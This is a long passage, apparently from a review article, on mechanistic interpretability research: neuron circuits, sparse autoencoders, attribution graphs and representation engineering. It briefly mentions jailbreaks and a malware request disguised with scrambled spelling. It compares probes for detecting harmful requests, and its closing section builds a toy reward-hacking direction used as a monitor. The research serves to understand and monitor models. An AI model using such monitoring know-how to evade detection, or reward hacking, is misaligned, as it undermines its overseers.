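If concepts can lie along any direction, it is unclear why the directions of single neurons should matter. Arora and colleagues, whose study of Llama traced the route from Dallas to Austin, give a mathematical reason. Suppose someone rotates the residual stream, replacing $h$ by $Rh$, and rotates every weight vector that reads from it in the same way. Nothing changes, apart from details of the rescaling step, because

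$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$$

The individual numbers in the residual stream therefore have no special status, but neurons do, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Rotating a layer's neurons before the nonlinearity, $\sigma(Rx)$, generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, $R\,\sigma(x)$.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

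Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to this preference, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average activation. They measured success by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb when it has only the circuit ($C$), all its neurons ($M$) or none of them ($\varnothing$). A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. A reverse test removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference. About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's nearly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, as did a similar number of SAE features.

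The wiring was less tidy. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### One main job per neuron

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim about what neurons mean. The essay counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls them its two poles. In models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

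$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first sum therefore acts as a gate, and the neuron is strongly active only when the gate is open. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the neuron either adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. A neuron can have a different role at each of these two poles, so neurons look simpler when the poles are counted separately.

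Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata offers these figures as a rough guide, because they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

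Cammarata explains most of the apparent exceptions by what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw it detect only the first and last would call it polysemantic.

Superposition and recursive generalization are different explanations of why things share a neuron. In superposition, the network groups things that seldom occur together, and the grouping reveals almost nothing about what they mean. Recursive generalization implies that each new trigger is close to an older one, which a researcher can check by following the neuron through training. The check is necessary because a chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so the explanation would otherwise be too easy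 to apply.

The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from image models. Cammarata re-examined the circuit in which a car neuron fed into dog neurons. If the network represented the car across those dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combination, but Cammarata found none that did. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in smaller versions should mix unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. This directly tests the shortage explanation, though in a network far simpler than a language model.

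### Testing written descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

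Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% means this probability typically falls by about 6%. The model's predictions therefore get slightly worse, and most of its weak activations make little difference to them.

The researchers then sorted each neuron's strong activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating many neurons as polysemantic and describing each by several components. In three open models, its descriptions matched the activations better than those of earlier methods that explain a neuron in a single pass.

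AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. Given only the description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text seldom mentions a neuron's specific topic. If the description said "Colorado", a judge could do well without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, counting only damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard with a vague description. The researchers still accept that some neurons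 are genuinely polysemantic.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most older studies described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also looked at what it contributes to the model's output. Whatever activates a neuron, its output vector $v_i$ stays the same. The simplest way to read this vector is to compare it with the direction $d_t$ that the model uses to score each possible next token $t$. Leaving aside the rescaling step and any effect through later layers, the neuron changes that score by

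$$a_i\,(v_i \cdot d_t)$$

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active when the model has to name either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to combine computer security with the New Testament if it is judged by what activates it, but its output has a single function, making "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention "John".

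A neuron's output could still be polysemantic if its vector combined two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

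The "John" neuron suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without assigning unrelated facts to a neuron at random. The model would use several neurons for each fact and reuse each neuron for several facts, much as 26 letters can spell far more than 26 words.

Looking at a neuron's outputs makes it easier to describe its effect, but doesn't show when it has that effect. To predict when the model will output "John", a researcher still has to find out what opens the neuron's gate, and those causes may be as varied as the older studies found.

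In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training anything. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. One would expect this difference if neurons' outputs are cleaner than their inputs, because detection depends on when a neuron is active and steering depends on what it writes.

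### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of removing weak activations in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each had to keep when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the three other tested families in which every neuron is available for every token.

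| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also question how typical the Goodfire figure is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together would lower this to 12% for the same loss. The router may also explain part of the result. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai have not yet run this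 check on the model that Goodfire used.

None of this shows that individual neurons are hard to read. A larger model might need more neurons because each covers a narrower concept, as in Cammarata's image models. inneratom-ai have announced a separate study that will test the 90% estimate by labelling neurons. Their count does show how long an explanation would be. At one description per second, it would take more than three days to read about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for one token.

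Arora and colleagues found 200 neurons sufficient for choosing a verb, but their test was much narrower than the count across 23 models. Their circuit had to preserve only the preference for one verb form over another, with the rest of the network kept at its average activity. In that count, the neurons had to preserve the model's predictions for every possible next token, with the rest of the network set to zero. A short list of neurons can therefore explain a particular contrast ("have" rather than "has") even where no short list explains everything the model predicts.

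### Descriptions that change with the texts

How researchers describe a neuron depends on the texts they show the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined BERT, an early language model from Google, by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to encode a simple concept in one set of texts, a different concept in a second set, and another in a third. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons examined in this way showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four sets of texts.

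Reading a neuron's output vector avoids part of the problem, because the vector is fixed once training ends. But the estimate that a neuron adds two concepts in at most 1% of cases still depends on which cases the researchers sampled. Tigges and colleagues had agents write new texts rather than relying only on a fixed set, but the agents were looking for texts that fitted the description, so they could have missed an unrelated trigger.

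In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on stranger material, such as random gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and new patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than a reader could guess from the prompt. A Colorado neuron that is active in a text about Denver does not meet this standard. One result from Shone and Dunlap comes closer, because neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that were deliberately trained into a model and that ordinary prompts did not reveal.

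*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that a basic unit should explain the model's internal activity accurately and keep a clear meaning when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully meet these criteria, and the paper proposes new units that do better in Gemma and Llama models.

### From readable neurons to the behaviour of the model

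Short, accurate descriptions of every neuron in a model may not be enough to explain how it reaches an answer. Every switching transistor in the 6502 can be accurately described as a switch, but this does not explain how the chip adds 3 and 6. A neuron's description is more informative because it includes what the neuron is about, but explaining the answer "Austin" also required the connections between the parts.

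Even when the individual neurons are well understood, the connections between them can be misleading. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one that reads from the residual stream has a strength of $w_j \cdot v_i$, where $v_i$ is the first neuron's output vector and $w_j$ is a vector of the second neuron's input weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so the output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Many pairs of neurons will therefore have some connection, whether or not it is useful.

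In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections between learned features and use the term "interference weights" for those that are useless or harmful to the model. They still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their warning applies to neurons too. Two readable parts that are never active together can have a strong connection, so someone who read the weights like a program would find steps that the model never carries out.

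In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests a way to reconcile this with the evidence that neurons are readable. On this view, a model near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in its neurons. If concepts overlapped in both places, errors like the false reading of 0.62 above would become too frequent, and correcting them would probably take more space than the overlap saved. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into separately used components, which found fewer components than neurons in the MLP layers. If this is right, a researcher can often trust what a neuron appears to represent but has to check each connection by experiment.

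*Zoom In* acknowledged in 2020 that a statement about a circuit covers much less than one about the whole model, but expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about behaviour into statements about circuits. Transluce, the organisation behind the neuron circuits in Llama, has also tried a method that avoids this work. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train one network to compress a model's activations and another to predict the model's behaviour from the compressed version. The training rewards correct predictions about the whole model, so nobody has to assemble them from descriptions of single neurons. Two of the four people who wrote the neuron circuits study also worked on this one.

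Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months, and new research on models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. When a model has broken a rule, investigators need to know what it was "thinking" at the time, and sooner than anyone could finish analyzing its neurons.

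## The view that features and circuits are the right unit

Researchers who gave up on neurons as the unit of explanation looked for better parts, and for an account of how those parts work together. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explained the reasoning behind this search by comparing a network with a compiled program. A compiler turns source code into binary instructions and drops the names and comments that made the code readable. A reverse engineer has only the binary and must work out what it does.

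| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| Processor that runs them | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

In this comparison, the trained network is the software. Someone who follows Olah reads *Donkey Kong* itself, not the processor that runs it.

The equation "y = x + 5" means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, but it means little until the researcher knows what both activations represent. Olah therefore considers finding the variables arguably the central task. Finding them also makes a large system manageable. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million joint states, but a researcher can understand them all from twenty descriptions. Olah thinks finding the variables matters even more than dividing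 a network into modules. A program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to follow than one written as a single giant function.

Supporters of this approach also draw an analogy with chips. Engineers studied the transistor so that they could treat it as a switch and ignore its internal physics. If researchers understood features and small circuits equally well, they could summarise what each one does and study larger parts. The argument depends on features being as insensitive to finer detail as logic gates are.

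### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They first tried to train networks whose neurons would be clean from the start, by forcing very few to be active at once. The neurons still mixed concepts, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four situations are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron marks only the first situation, the model has to guess among three tokens in the other cases. If it marks the first two together, the model always guesses between two:

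$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The second loss is lower, so training favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

They therefore left the network as it was and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original activations:

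$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector of neuron activations, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

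The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the features' total activity, weighted by $\lambda$. The SAE has more features (4,096 in the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely) than the layer has neurons, so it could represent the same activations in many ways. The penalty pushes training toward representations with little activity.

For example, suppose the SAE has learned the directions of the five concepts stored in two neurons. The directions are 72 degrees apart, $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The neurons' activations are (1, 0), which is the direction of concept 0.

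| Description of (1, 0) | Squared error | Total activity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.62 of each neighbour of concept 0 | 0 | 3.24 | 0.324 |
| 1 of concept 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 of concept 0 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |

The two neighbours could rebuild the activations perfectly, but with more than three times the loss of concept 0. The description with the lowest loss uses the right concept, but with a strength slightly too low, a known bias that later designs try to reduce.

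The objective can also favor the wrong description. If concepts 0 and 2 are both present, their directions add up to exactly 0.62 of concept 1. Describing the activations as concept 1 incurs a penalty of 0.062, while the correct description incurs 0.2. The penalty works only if such combinations are rare. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses SAEs to illustrate that every method depends on prior assumptions. Anyone who trains an SAE assumes that a network represents features as directions and that few are active at once. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description.

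### From features to a graph

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how they lead to the next ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects another. The paper used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

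Simply replacing the neurons with these features makes a poor copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, the copy chose the same next token for only half of a set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in, so the copy's output matches the original exactly. They also fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. With these held constant, the effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

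$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct paths to the second. As an invented example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error contributes −0.1, the total input to "Texas" is 2.5, and "Texas" becomes active if its threshold is lower than that.

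Doing this for all active features gives an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and its arrows are the products. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output, typically a tenth of them, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

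### The route through Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" in two steps, finding Texas and then choosing its capital, and Lindsey and colleagues tested each step separately. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed "Dallas", and gave answers that were not capitals when they suppressed "say a capital", as one would expect if finding the state and choosing a capital are separate operations. When they replaced Texas with places other than US states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

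The team chose its groups and labels before running these tests, which makes the results more convincing. But some of the agreement was automatic. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer always match the graph. Changes in Haiku's answer are not guaranteed to match it, and the researchers considered them the most important evidence.

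The labels leave out much of what the features do. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which had little to do with this question. Another feature makes "Austin" less likely where it is the probable next word. The researchers suspect it regulates the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

Another of the researchers' circuits was harder to foresee than the step through Texas, which a person could guess from the question alone. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

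The 6502 adds numbers column by column, but Haiku has no such adder. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features look up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the total. Later features combine the two results into 95. Someone who looked only for the textbook method would have missed this one. Ameisen and colleagues could check their feature labels against every pair of numbers, and found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of text. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list every case.

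### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them insight into only about a quarter of their prompts, partly because the graphs hold the attention pattern fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not how Haiku identified B as correct.

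The errors are another gap, because they appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no meaning. When researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may give a certain answer because something switched a feature off.

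Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping features by hand, but the level of the explanation is then partly their choice.

Finally, a transcoder can give the right outputs through the wrong steps. *Circuit Tracing* compares how the copy and the original respond to the same disturbance. Their responses are similar one layer later, but differ more with every further layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a transcoder on a toy network whose logic the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this error. Preliminary evidence suggests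 that similar discrepancies occur in real language models. Because the tool is known to favour shortcuts, the two-step route through Texas is easier to believe than the direct one from Dallas to Austin in the same graph.

### Circuit tracing in 2026

Labelling a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. It described each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes, then grouped the descriptions. Labelling a small graph this way cost about five cents. They tested the method on graphs of Google's Gemma 2 2B responding to 100 two-step questions about capitals. The middle step was a US state in 50 questions and a country in the other 50. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97 cases. In two others it missed the middle-step features, and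 in the last the trimmed graph contained none.

GPT-5 mini was given each question and the model's most likely answers, so it could have guessed that Texas should appear. The interventions help rule this out. Switching off the groups GPT-5 mini had found lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it, even for questions Gemma got wrong. Capitals are also an easy case, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

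Patel and colleagues also searched for circuits nobody had predicted. They labelled the graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another model choose ten for review, and found two of the ten interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

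*ADAG* (2026) automates the same work for circuits made of neurons, and much of the method therefore does not depend on whether neurons or features are the right unit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces an image generator, but each graph covers only one feature at one position and one step of the process, far less than a whole picture.

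### Explanatory optimism

Finding a network's variables helps only if people can understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can "explanatory optimism". The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the class.

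The assumption would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to a model's computation but which no explanation, training or tool could make intelligible to a person. A concept that people merely lack a word for doesn't count, because they could learn it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research would fail without at least the weak form, because of the kind of explanation researchers want. Such an explanation has to trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output and match the model's intermediate steps, not just predict the right output. Suppose the group between "Dallas" and "Austin" stood for something no person could grasp. Researchers could still measure its arrows and might use it to change the answer, but they could not say what the model had computed. If most steps were like this, the graph would be accurate but explain almost nothing.

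Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the assumption is true, but they suggest an analogy that might lead to an argument. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above a certain threshold can understand one another in a similar way. The experiments on Haiku do not settle whether the assumption is true. The successes show that some important concepts are familiar, but they are a selected sample. The failures came partly from attention and transcoder errors, which would cause failures even if Haiku had no alien concepts.

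### Simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests

If SAEs find the variables a network uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the task of detecting harmful requests to a model. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on new kinds of request, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

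Instead, the ordinary probe did better. It was nearly perfect, even on data sets and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that were not in its training data. On the new data, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one in more than 99.9% of pairs. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

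The SAE may have done badly because it failed to learn the right concepts. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. They cite similarly disappointing results from other teams and have made SAE research a lower priority.

Goodfire replies that tests of this kind have mostly used clean labels and new data much like the old, so they may understate the value of SAEs in real use. The objection about similar data doesn't apply to the DeepMind experiment, which deliberately changed the kind of request. A better reply is that a probe can find only what someone has already thought to label, whereas SAEs helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data that it hadn't labelled. A feature for question marks separated the harmless examples from the harmful ones, because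 only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this flaw before comparing the methods, and the removal also helped the ordinary probe. But the team notes that others have found such flaws with simpler tools.

### How much of the model an SAE preserves

When researchers replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model gets worse at predicting text. Bushnaq argues that the usual way of reporting this hides how much worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, inserting the SAE raises it to 3, and deleting the activations raises it to 13. By the usual measure, the SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%. But the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen from about 14% to 5%.

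Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports the best result Bushnaq knew of, from SAEs trained on GPT-4. With a 16-million-feature SAE inserted at a single layer, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. These conversions are rough, and circuits need features at many layers, so the damage may add up. Attribution graphs avoid the loss in performance by adding the reconstruction errors back, but then part of what produces the model's answer has no interpretation.

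A larger SAE might reduce the errors, but Bushnaq also doubts that one list of features could be enough. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Circuits that recall facts about elephants read the "elephant" direction, while circuits that judge whether something will fit through a door read "size", for houses as well as animals. If researchers list the animals, a circuit that uses size has small connections to all 1,000 of them. If they list the attributes, every fact about elephants depends on 50 entries. Listing both and splitting the activity between them makes every circuit messy.

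One objection is that the attributes are the real units, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. Bushnaq answers that some circuits respond to that particular combination, and would be almost impossible to recognise if described in terms of attributes. In Olah's terms, different parts of the program divide the same memory into different variables. Bushnaq would therefore start by splitting the weights into simple circuits, then infer the features from what each circuit reads and writes.

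### A circuit that depended on the answer format

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers traced a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, to learn how it converts the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter beside it. Attribution graphs skip this kind of step because it depends on attention. The researchers found a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that contributed most to the choice of letter. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter, apparently by its place in the list. These heads compare vectors, which the researchers could reduce to a few dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions.

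Then they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, which hardly changes the task for a person. But the explanation based on list position now accounted for only part of what the heads did.

The original finding was still correct for questions labelled A to D, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the way Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions in general. The evidence for the route through Texas is similarly limited because even the 100 questions from 2026 were all about capitals. Ameisen and colleagues say each of their graphs is valid only for its own prompt, and they see finding circuits that hold for every input as the field's long-term goal.

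## The view that patterns across many neurons come first

The Chinchilla circuit took months of work, and its explanation partly failed when the answer letters changed. Some researchers conclude that explanations should start with the joint activity of many neurons, whichever connections produce it, rather than with tracing parts and connections. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They prefer representation engineering, a method introduced in a 2023 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote.

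### The argument against tracing mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott think language models are complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale properties. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also think language models may have no step-by-step reasoning that a person could follow. Similarly, a driver who chooses one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why, because too many small influences led to the choice.

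The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but researchers want an explanation that a person can keep in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that such an explanation could fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If it could, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. A short explanation might keep the main patterns, but it would drop the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, which are often dangerous.

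They also point to past disappointments, including the BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the texts and the test in which SAEs did worse than a simple probe. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, were another disappointment. In one test, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so they revealed little about what the network had learned.

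The last premise is that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that we learn less from single parts than from the organisation between them. They would give research on mechanisms fewer resources, but would not end all of it.

### Connected cells or whole populations

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, takes its names for the two sides from David Barack and John Krakauer. The Sherringtonian view explains thought in terms of particular cells and the connections between them, as Charles Sherrington explained reflexes. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it in terms of the activity of populations of cells.

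Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and must decide whether most of them are moving left or right. On the first view, cells that respond to motion send signals to other cells, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. On the second view, the activity of all the cells at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per cell. The point moves as the evidence builds up, and its path explains the decision. The cells' combined activity builds up steadily, even though the activity of many single cells does not.

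On the Hopfieldian view, wiring matters because it explains why the population behaves as it does, but only the population's behaviour explains the decision. Some neuroscientists want to combine the two views. Barack and Krakauer both took part in a session on how to do so at the 2023 CCN conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

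### Finding a direction and steering along it

Representation engineering has two stages, which the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls reading and control. For reading, researchers prepare prompts that differ in one concept. To study honesty, for example, they can give a model the same task with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie. They record the activations at one layer in both cases and look for a direction that separates them. The simplest choice is the difference between the two averages:

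$$d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-, \qquad v = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the activations with and without the concept, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples, and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. Zou and colleagues mostly used a related method that finds the direction along which the differences between pairs vary most. It needs no labels, and 5 to 128 examples were typically enough.

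For a small example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the concept is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended. The activations are (4, 2) and (6, 4) in two passages where the model hacks, and (1, 0) and (3, −2) in two where it doesn't. The averages are (5, 3) and (2, −1), so

$$d = (3, 4), \qquad \lVert d \rVert = 5, \qquad v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

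Researchers score a new activation $h$ by computing $p = v \cdot h$. The two hacking passages score 4 and 6.8, and the others score 0.6 and 0.2. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds 2.

For control, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can add the same multiple of $v$ to every activation, or they can cap the score, which changes only activations above a threshold $\tau$:

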